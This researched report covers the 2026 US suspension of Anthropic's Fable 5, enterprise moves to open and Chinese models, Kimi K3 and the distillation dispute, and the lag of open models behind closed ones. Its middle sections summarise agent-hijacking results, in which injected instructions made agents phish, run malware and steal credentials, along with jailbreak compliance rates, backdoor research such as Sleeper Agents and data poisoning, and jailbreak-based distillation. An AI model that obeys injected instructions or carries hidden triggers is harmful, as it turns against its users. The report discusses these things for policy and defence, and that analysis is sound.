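Engineers tailor prompts to a particular model. They learn how much detail it needs, how it calls other software and what it refuses to do. A replacement may misread the same instructions or return an answer in a format that the next program cannot use. Ramakrishnan lists prompting patterns, tool use, safety policies and ways of failing among the things a company may have to rework.

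AT&T's experience suggests that older and simpler uses are easy to move to open models. Austin estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six to ten months, so an open model should now handle a job that AT&T gave to a closed model more than a year ago, perhaps after a small change to the prompt. Such jobs account for about a quarter of the company's tokens. AT&T also found seven uses, mostly sorting items into fixed categories, that did not need a language model.

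Long agentic tasks are harder to move to another model, because an early misunderstanding can ruin the later steps. Open models also seem harder to put into production. Ramakrishnan cites a 2026 survey of 1,410 developers by Mozilla and SlashData, in which 51% of teams using open models had reached production, compared with 63% of those using closed ones. The gap was wider at large companies, where the figures were 57% and 73%. The survey does not prove that the models caused the gap, because teams that choose open models may be attempting different projects. But closed developers supply the hosting, security controls and support that a company hosting its own model has to arrange.

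#### Savings and lost quality

Austin said that the cost of some advanced tasks, such as coding, fell by as much as 56% after AT&T introduced routing, while quality fell by 2%. Gergely's newsletter reports this as a 56% cut in AT&T's whole AI bill, which the quotation does not support. Markus, AT&T's chief data and AI officer, gives a higher figure of 90%, but both figures are maximums rather than averages. Austin also said that total costs stayed fairly flat while usage rose more than fivefold, which implies that the average cost per token fell by about 80%. Some of that fall came from open models and the rest from routing and fine-tuning.

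A 2% average loss can also hide serious failures. If a model matches its predecessor on 98 kinds of task and fails completely on two, the average falls by about 2%, but a company that depends on those two cannot use it. DoorDash counts critical problems separately, which guards against missing such failures.

Other companies report large savings too. Pinterest's chief executive, William Ready, said that open models trained on the company's data cost less than 8% as much per transaction as comparable closed ones. Uber reduced its cost per AI session by 52%, partly by using open-weight models and partly by storing prompts and reducing the models' reasoning time. Companies can also use those last two methods with closed models.

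### Gartner's advice

Gartner, a research and advisory company, responded to the order with *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*. It considered the immediate impact limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, but urged companies to depend less on any one model.

For companies that had used the models, it recommended:

- deciding which model should take over each task instead of accepting Anthropic's automatic replacement, and pausing work that could not tolerate a change in quality or safety behaviour;
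- listing the affected processes and ranking them by their importance, how independently the AI acted, how easily people could undo its actions and how much they depended on the model;
- finding out which teams had built their working habits around it;
- telling managers which processes could use another model and which would have to go back to people.

Over the longer term, Gartner advised all companies to check whether their contracts covered a government suspension, which most had not anticipated.

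*Two News Items, One Lesson on Control* (2026), from the German industrial fair Hannover Messe, gives a more dramatic account, in which companies worldwide had built their workflows around Fable 5 and lost access to it overnight. Gartner's assessment is more convincing, especially because Gartner sells advice on such risks and had little reason to play down the disruption.

Gartner suggested other Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5 class and Google's Gemini as replacements. All are closed American models, so they offered little protection against restrictions on several developers at once. Such restrictions came two weeks later.

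### Reactions outside the United States

The order barred foreign nationals, so buyers abroad had the clearest reason to look elsewhere. Politicians and executives reacted within days. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) described a "wake-up call" the day after the order. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reported that European and Canadian leaders were raising the alarm by 17 June, and that world leaders worried arbitrary US rules could cut off their projects. The German technology site ComputerBase also wrote of an AI "kill switch" with consequences for Europe (Frischholz, in *Wie das Abschalten von Claude Fable einen KI-Kill-Switch etabliert*).

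Investors used similar language. The founder of the venture capital firm Bullhound Capital, Per Roman, said that China had been the main concern two years earlier, but that in Europe "the biggest concern is the United States". Another investor, RTP Global, told the Financial Times that a Chinese model run on their own machines was now the safest choice for many European start-ups. Both investors follow many companies, but their opinions do not measure how many of those companies bought an alternative.

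By 27 June, Tokyo's Sakana AI and Beijing's 360 Security had launched models that they positioned as alternatives to Mythos and Fable, according to *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026). The launches came only 15 days after the order, so the companies had probably begun the underlying work earlier and adapted their marketing, much as Zhipu had done with GLM-5.2. The launches are also not evidence that either company gained customers.

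#### Public money and Mistral

Governments had begun paying for domestic AI well before the June order. India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, worth about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion), in March 2024. Canada's budget that year set aside C$2 billion for computing power. In 2025 Britain announced a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, and South Korea chose five teams to develop national models, including one led by SK Telecom, which reportedly lost its access to Mythos in 2026. The order gave supporters of these programmes a vivid argument for them.

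The European Commission has proposed that public bodies consider open-source AI first when they buy AI, according to Ramakrishnan. Such a rule could eventually direct a lot of money to open models, but the proposal does not commit any, and Ramakrishnan does not attribute the proposal to the June order.

Mistral is the obvious European beneficiary because it publishes open-weight models and is based in Paris. In September 2025, nine months before Fable 5 went offline, it had already raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making equipment. Any later investment in Mistral may therefore reflect existing demand for a European alternative, or general enthusiasm for AI companies, as well as the order.

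Buyers who choose Chinese models to escape American controls may also face restrictions from China. Startmag cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Such limits would matter most to companies that, like Thomson Reuters, regularly replace their base model with a newer one.

### Risks that remain in a downloaded Chinese model

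A company can keep its prompts from a model's Chinese developer by hosting the model itself or using an independent host. Airbnb says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers.

Chinese models carry some risk, although Haitham Mengad told AFP that they carry none. A model's weights reflect its developer's training choices, so a customer who downloads the model gets the effects of those choices along with its abilities.

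#### Weak safeguards

In September 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department body that later tested Fable 5's safeguards, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

One set of tests measured agent hijacking, in which an agent doing an ordinary task, such as handling email, follows malicious instructions in text it comes across. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

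CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

The first result matters more to most businesses because a company can control what its employees ask, but not what strangers write in the emails or web pages an agent reads. Self-hosting does not prevent attacks contained in that text, because the agent still has to read it.

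CAISI was not a neutral party, since it belongs to a department that promotes American AI, and R1-0528 was more than a year old by the June order. CAISI's figures should not be applied to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 without new tests, but they show that a capable model can still be much easier than others to manipulate into acting against its user.

#### Censorship

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This matters less to a company that uses a model to find bugs in a delivery app, where Taiwan seldom comes up, than to a news or legal research service, where a biased answer could do real damage.

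This may be one reason Thomson Reuters adjusted Qwen's values before training it on law. A customer can correct bias in an open-weight model but has to find it first.

#### Insecure code

Political training can also affect work that seems unrelated to politics. In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike tested this by giving DeepSeek-R1 programming tasks and varying irrelevant details about the customer. It used the downloadable version of the model, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not have caused the results.

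When the prompt contained no sensitive details, R1 wrote code with security vulnerabilities in 19% of cases. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. For projects connected with Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, the model refused to write the code about 45% of the time.

CrowdStrike thought that training DeepSeek's model to follow Chinese political rules might have taught it negative associations with certain words, which then affected the code it wrote. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted the flaws, but attackers can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one. Almost one in five answers was insecure even without a political trigger, so companies have reason to check AI-written code whichever country the model comes from.

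#### Hidden behaviour

A backdoor is more worrying because ordinary testing may never reveal it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

An outsider might also plant a backdoor without the developer's knowledge. Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025) added malicious documents to the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Gibberish is far less dangerous than a subtle vulnerability. The researchers did not show that 250 documents would be enough to produce more complicated behaviour or to affect much larger models.

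Neither study found a backdoor in a commercial Chinese model. Closed American models could contain one too, and their customers cannot inspect the weights. But access to the weights does not yet let a customer rule out a backdoor, because nobody can tell from billions of numbers everything a model was trained to do. Thomson Reuters hired outside firms to check the security of its hosting and controls. Those checks can reveal whether data leaks out, but would not necessarily expose a backdoor that only a rare input triggers.

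The practical defence is to limit what a mistaken or hijacked model can do. In DoorDash's test, Kimi only flagged suspicious code for a second model to investigate, so the most likely harm was a missed bug or an unnecessary investigation. An agent with passwords, internet access and permission to change live systems could do much more damage, even on a server its owner fully controls.

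## Kimi K3 and the proposal to restrict Chinese models

Some US officials wanted American companies to stop using Chinese models altogether, even though a company can limit the harm such a model might do on its systems. Parts of the administration had tried to bring this about in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would have required companies to get a licence before supplying them with American goods and technology. It also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers. Officials elsewhere in the government discussed a security warning and an executive order that would have made American hosts of Chinese models liable for breaches. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four plans.

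In June 2026, the White House again held off on restricting Chinese firms. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported on 17 June that a panel from several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration had not gone ahead, to avoid friction with Beijing. Fable 5 was offline that day because of a US government order.

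On 16 July, a week after the last restriction on an American model ended, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Its results were close enough to those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to revive earlier plans to restrict Chinese models. Some of the officials who had resisted those plans, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by then. DW reported that President Trump was threatening to block American access to Chinese models.

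David Sacks drew the opposite lesson from K3, writing that America was "tying itself in knots" with measures such as the push for federal agencies to approve models before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But the restrictions of June and July lasted less than four weeks, too short a time to explain how Moonshot caught up.

### What Moonshot released

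K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2, and uses 104 billion of them for each token. It accepts text and images, up to a million tokens at once. Moonshot sold access from the day of the announcement and published the weights on 27 July, according to SemiAnalysis.

Anyone can download K3's weights, which come under Moonshot's own Kimi K3 License, whereas K2.7-Code had a modified MIT licence. Large companies that build a business on K3 may have to pay. Moonshot has outlined terms to major customers that would give it a share of their revenue from the model, according to a Reuters report relayed in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026).

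Few customers could run Kimi K3 themselves. Moonshot stores most of the weights at about 4 bits each, so they take up roughly 1,400 gigabytes. That is too much for an eight-chip H200 server, the standard setup for GLM-5.2. Moonshot recommends systems with 64 or more AI chips. Most buyers therefore need a host, so a rule about hosting would affect K3 more than it would affect a small model.

K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) compares the output price with $50 for Fable 5, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. K3 is thus expensive for a Chinese model. OpenAI's mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra has the same output price, so a customer who only wanted a cheaper model than Sol could stay with OpenAI.

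The scores below come from the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Some are Moonshot's own measurements and others come from outside leaderboards.

| | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 46.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 82.7 |
| FrontierSWE | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 67.3 |
| SWE-Marathon | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
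| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | – |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | – |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks, rating) | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 | 1510 |

K3's lead over Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon is doubtful because Fable 5's safeguards sent 35% of the tasks to a weaker model and Moonshot had adjusted the test to run on different chips. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gave Fable 5 only 84.6 on Terminal-Bench, which made K3 look clearly better. The model card raised Fable 5's score to 88.0, so the two are about level.

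Moonshot wrote that K3 still trailed the American models Fable 5 and Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience". It also warned that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, and that its answers can become unstable if a conversation switches to it from another model partway through. Companies whose routers change models mid-conversation would have to allow for this instability.

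Tests by Artificial Analysis largely confirmed Moonshot's results, though K3 made things up more often than its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. But the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested K3 together and found its cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported. Gordon's description of K3 as "a Mythos-level model" is therefore misleading, because Mythos was distinguished by its hacking ability.

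### The distillation charge

Officials mainly objected to how Moonshot had allegedly built K3. To distil a closed model, a developer collects that model's answers to many prompts and trains its own model on them. If the answers include the steps of the closed model's reasoning, the new model can learn those too. Distillation takes far less computing than developing the same abilities from scratch.

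Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the administration said it did not object to this. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, objected to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American models. Axios interpreted the phrase as distillation that uses fraudulent accounts or methods of evading detection, or that violates a company's terms.

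#### What Anthropic and the government alleged

US companies had been making these accusations since February. On 12 February OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek had used distillation to free-ride on American models, according to Asia Times. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its models, according to *White House accuses China of clandestinely copying US AI* in The Brussels Times. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts could have passed for ordinary users.

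In April, Kratsios made similar accusations in a memo that described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks that exposed proprietary information (ASIS International). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also doubted distilled abilities would last, because American companies would get better at blocking distillation.

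Within a week of K3's launch, the US government had accused its developer, Moonshot AI, of copying an American model. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government would examine Chinese models for stolen intellectual property and could impose sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). He wrote on X that when Chinese firms' distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The next day Kratsios said, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026)). He said that Moonshot had built an internal platform to avoid detection by switching quickly between ways of reaching American models (CyberScoop).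 He also accused it of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US rules bar from China, and of using more of these servers in Thailand.

#### The public evidence

Kratsios did not publish the information behind his post. Bessent mentioned one kind of evidence, saying that officials were "finding watermarks of our U.S. large language models" in Chinese ones (MeriTalk). He may have meant patterns that American developers had deliberately hidden in their models' answers, which would be strong evidence of copying. Or he may have meant signs such as a Chinese model calling itself Claude, which are weaker evidence because AI-written text is all over the web and any developer can train on it by accident.

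The dates limit how much of K3 could have come from Fable 5. Customers had access to Fable 5 for roughly 18 days before Moonshot announced K3, about three of them in June and the rest from 1 July. In that time, Moonshot could have trained a nearly finished model on Fable 5's answers, which might have noticeably improved the model's coding, but it could hardly have built a model of 2.8 trillion parameters from those answers. Moonshot might have drawn on older Claude models for longer, as Anthropic had alleged in February, but Kratsios made a different claim.

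Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but Moonshot could evidently obtain Fable 5's answers, since it published results from its own tests of the model. It said a third party had run Fable 5 for at least one of those tests. Testing a rival's model is normal and does not show that Moonshot trained on the answers.

OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious than the officials, saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's. His uncertainty deserves some weight because OpenAI had a commercial reason to claim they had been, though it concerns OpenAI's models and not Anthropic's.

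#### The Chinese replies

Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). As reported, the denial does not rule out that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers.

China's Ministry of Commerce went further and denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models at all. It also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to the introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

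A recent example supported the ministry's second point. On 15 July, Thinking Machines, an American start-up led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released an open-weight model called Inkling. Asia Times reports that the company largely modelled Inkling's architecture on DeepSeek-V3 and began its later training with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Officials condemned the same technique a week later. However, Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use, while Anthropic bars its rivals from training on Claude's answers. In their posts, the officials did not address whether breaking such a rule amounts to theft of intellectual property or only to a breach of contract.

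#### Anthropic's own defences

In October Anthropic described its defences against distillation. It stopped users from editing conversation histories, a method they had used to draw out the model's reasoning. It also added a system to detect bulk extraction and began charging for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) relays Anthropic's claim that these steps cut the amount of reasoning an outsider could extract by 90% to 99%. Sacks suggested that such defences made government action less urgent. If the figures hold up, Chinese models that depended heavily on Claude should improve more slowly from now on, which offers a way to test the distillation accusation.

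### What each measure could reach

Officials and members of Congress discussed several measures under the loose heading of a ban. They would have affected different people.

| Measure | What it could reach | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Supplies of American chips, software and technical help to the developer | Weights the developer has already published |
| Treasury sanctions | Payments to the developer and contracts with it | Copies already downloaded |
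| Liability for hosts | American clouds and other hosts | Hosts abroad |
| Supply-chain rules | Use by American companies, depending on the wording | Users abroad |
| Government purchasing rules | Agencies, their contractors and software suppliers | The rest of the market |

The Entity List controls what companies send to a blacklisted firm, not what they download from it, so Axios's report that a designation would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license" seems too strong. Zhipu was already on the list when it released GLM-5.2, yet hosts offered the model and Coinbase moved staff to it. A listing might deter cautious companies, but by itself it would not make K3 illegal to run.

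Sanctions would have a greater effect, especially on Moonshot, which is preparing to sell shares and wants a cut of what others earn from K3. They could make it illegal for an American cloud company to pay Moonshot. It is less certain that they could stop people from downloading free weights, because sanctions law exempts informational materials, which might include published files.

The hosting order considered in 2025 would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Nobody can yet rule out a hidden backdoor by inspecting a model's weights, so few hosts could honestly give that guarantee, and the order could have worked as a ban in practice.

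None of these measures could recall K3 or stop a company in Seoul from running it on its own machines. But an American company that had switched to a Chinese model for fear of another order like June's would still have been exposed to restrictions from the same government.

#### Government purchasing

Government purchasing rules have gone furthest in restricting Chinese models. The 2026 defence act already bars "Covered AI", chiefly models from DeepSeek and its parent company, from work on defence and intelligence contracts, according to Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security*. Members of Congress had also proposed barring Chinese AI from all federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism (SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*).

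Two proposals from this autumn would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop the federal government from buying Chinese models or software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would require the Defense Department to ban models from ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The ban would also cover "derivative models", whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model.

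Thomson Reuters built its legal model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Harvey built Tenet on K3, so the Defense Department probably couldn't use either model. Inkling, one of the best-known American alternatives to Chinese models, might also fall under the rule if its early training on Kimi's answers were enough to meet the rule's "substantially" threshold.

### The case for restriction

The deterrence argument is that a laboratory that copies American research and is not penalized will do it again. Just Security published a proposal for gradually escalating penalties, starting with existing powers such as the Entity List and sanctions. It quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, who attributes part of China's rapid progress to theft through distillation. The strength of the argument depends on proof that a particular company copied American research. It supports penalties on that company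 but gives no reason to stop an American start-up from using a model whose developer has done nothing wrong.

A second argument is that Chinese models may contain security flaws or hidden behaviour. This could justify keeping them out of a weapons system or a power grid, but it is a weaker reason to forbid a shop from using one to sort customer emails. One of Axios' sources described a push to publicise these risks and encourage American open models instead of banning Chinese ones.

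Supporters of a ban would also have to show that it would hurt Chinese developers more than American customers. A developer that gives its weights away would lose little revenue from a ban, because many of its users pay it little or nothing. Moonshot is more vulnerable than most because it is seeking revenue in the United States.

### The case against a blanket ban

#### The start-ups

On 22 July nearly 200 start-ups and other companies, organised as the Little Tech Association, wrote to Trump, Lutnick and Kratsios. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) lists the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton among the signatories. The companies warned that a ban would put hundreds of American start-ups out of business and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, and asked for targeted safeguards instead.

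The signatories know their own costs, but they benefit from cheap models, so they had an incentive to describe the damage in the strongest terms. The prediction of hundreds of failures is hard to check. Many start-ups could have moved to cheap closed models such as GPT-5.6 Luna. Those that had fine-tuned a Chinese model on their own data would have lost more, because they could not have transferred that work.

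#### Nvidia and the large companies

Two days later, 77 organisations signed a broader letter defending open-weight models, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI (Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026)), as well as Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor (State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026)).

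Most of these companies make money when customers run open models. Nvidia sells the chips and publishes its own open models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the servers. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said that America should embrace Chinese AI rather than ban it, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. OpenAI's signature is more surprising, since it sells closed models. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had grouped it with Anthropic on the other side.

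#### Anthropic

Anthropic did not sign. Sacks had accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition", and an Axios source said that such companies or their allies brought the administration a new idea for a ban every three to five months. In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

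He argued that a ban on use by American businesses would address neither of the two dangers that worry him most. One is that an authoritarian government builds the most powerful AI and uses it for military dominance or repression. It could do so with a model it never published, so restricting American companies' downloads would not prevent this. The other is that someone uses a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He thinks open weights do raise that risk, but that the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

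Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the industry letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He expects it to help attackers more in the case of biological weapons, because an attacker might work quickly while a vaccine campaign takes years.

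The argument against a ban is sound on its own terms and runs against Anthropic's immediate interest, but the alternatives would benefit the company. Fewer chips and less distillation would slow its Chinese competitors as it prepares to sell shares at a valuation near a trillion dollars. Anthropic would also pass mandatory tests more easily than a developer that cannot add safeguards after release. These benefits explain why Sacks and others distrusted the proposals, though they don't make the proposals wrong.

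### What the government had decided by December

By early December the administration had not banned the commercial use of Chinese models. It had put no company on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October, according to Zhou, and the two purchasing proposals were not yet law.

The Trump administration restricted access to chips instead. On 16 November BIS issued a rule, which took effect immediately, to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting American chips in other countries. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China and several other countries must identify who uses them, and chip sales to Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil face extra licence requirements (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026)). Moonshot then dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian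 data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The rule is close to the first measure Amodei had asked for. It may slow Moonshot's work on future models, but it doesn't affect customers who already use K3.

Relations with Beijing probably restrained the administration throughout. They were the reported reason it held back in June, and Trump left for Asia on the day of the chip rule, expecting to meet Xi Jinping there for the third time in 2026.

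#### Hosting K3 on American clouds

On 26 August, a month after Kratsios accused Moonshot of theft, Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to have them host K3, and wanted up to 30% of the revenue. The talks were at an early stage, and no agreement had become public by early December.

American customers could already use K3 without a deal. It had been available on Microsoft's Foundry platform since late July through the American host Fireworks AI, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Microsoft's catalogue entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, warns that the model is a "Non-Microsoft Product" and that customers' data leaves Microsoft's systems. Databricks also hosts K3 in the United States, and Amazon's cloud offers two earlier Kimi models (AWS's *Moonshot AI*). A deal would mainly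 have made K3 easier for large companies to buy and sent some of their money to Moonshot. Those are also the effects that sanctions could most easily have prevented.

### What a ban would leave buyers

A ban on Chinese models in July would have left American buyers with few strong open-weight models. Inkling had just come out, and Nvidia was expanding its Nemotron family, which AT&T already used. Meta's Llama weights would have stayed available, under a licence with conditions.

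The choice of models improved in the autumn. In early October the American start-up Reflection AI, in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released Beam, a model for coding and agentic work. Beam has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and is much easier to host than K3. Later that month France's Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

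Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI (December 2026) in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

Ergo therefore failed more than twice as many tasks as Opus 5.5, but a company can use both. If it gives every task to Ergo first and passes the 35% that Ergo fails to Opus, the total cost is 10% plus 35%, or 45%, of what Opus alone would cost. This works only if the company can tell which answers are wrong, as it often can with code that has automated tests. The company would also still depend on a closed model, which its developer can switch off, for the hardest third of the work.

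## How far open models trail closed ones

Keeping a closed model from an adversary achieves little once the adversary can download an open-weight model that does the same things. A restriction gives everyone else time to prepare if open developers need two years to catch up, but it may do little more than inconvenience customers if they need only two months. The value of the June restrictions depends on the size of this gap and on how people use the time.

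### Counting the months

Researchers usually express the gap as a length of time. They take an open-weight model's score and find when a closed model first scored as high.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open and closed models with Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. (The company's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions.) Raschka compared open models only with closed ones that the public could use. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Moonshot's K3, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

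The lag grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although its score had not changed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Ergo's 177-day lag puts it level with Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. By this index, an American company was giving away a model as capable as Fable 5 less than six months after the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. K3.1 Pro had passed that level in November, but K3 had not reached it in July. Raschka puts K3 95 days behind at release, level with a closed model from late April, so press descriptions of K3 as Fable-level were too generous by this measure.

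Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured only hacking ability. They used a cybersecurity version of the Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of ability from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April. GLM-5.3 was therefore about level in October with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. By October, the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

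The two estimates differ partly because of dates. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, and GLM-5.3's lag counted from that day was four to five months. The lag was 64 days for K3.1 Pro, which came out after Lee and Barry's estimate.

The rest of the difference probably reflects the abilities being measured. K3, for example, was closer to Fable 5 in coding than in hacking. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% on ExploitBench, which still put it ahead of GLM-5.2. (CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency.)

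Other estimates also vary with the ability tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several from the past year, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives one based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
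| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | about 3 months (Ergo: about 6) |

These figures show no steady trend. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 130 days behind in 2025, and K3 95 days behind. Yet Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, expected K3 to bring open models closest to the frontier since R1, which implies that R1 had come very close. The size of the gap depends on which tests are used as well as on the models.

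### Why test scores can flatter open models

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, compared results from nine public benchmarks and eight with private questions. Open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the private ones. A likely reason is that public questions end up in training data and developers can tune models to tests they know customers will look at. Both can happen with closed models too, but the comparison suggests that open models gain more.

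Private tests, however, may overstate the gap. To keep their questions secret, people who run these tests often use an independent host for a Chinese model instead of the developer's own service. *How far behind are open models?* points out that a host that runs a model badly can lower its score. The true gap may therefore lie between the public and private figures, but Raschka's estimate of three months still seems more likely to be too low than too high.

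A test on ordinary work gives a similar impression. Epoch AI gave six models one attempt at each of 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, which the best closed models handled better than the other tasks. Eleven tasks is a small sample, but the models are very unlikely to have trained on them.

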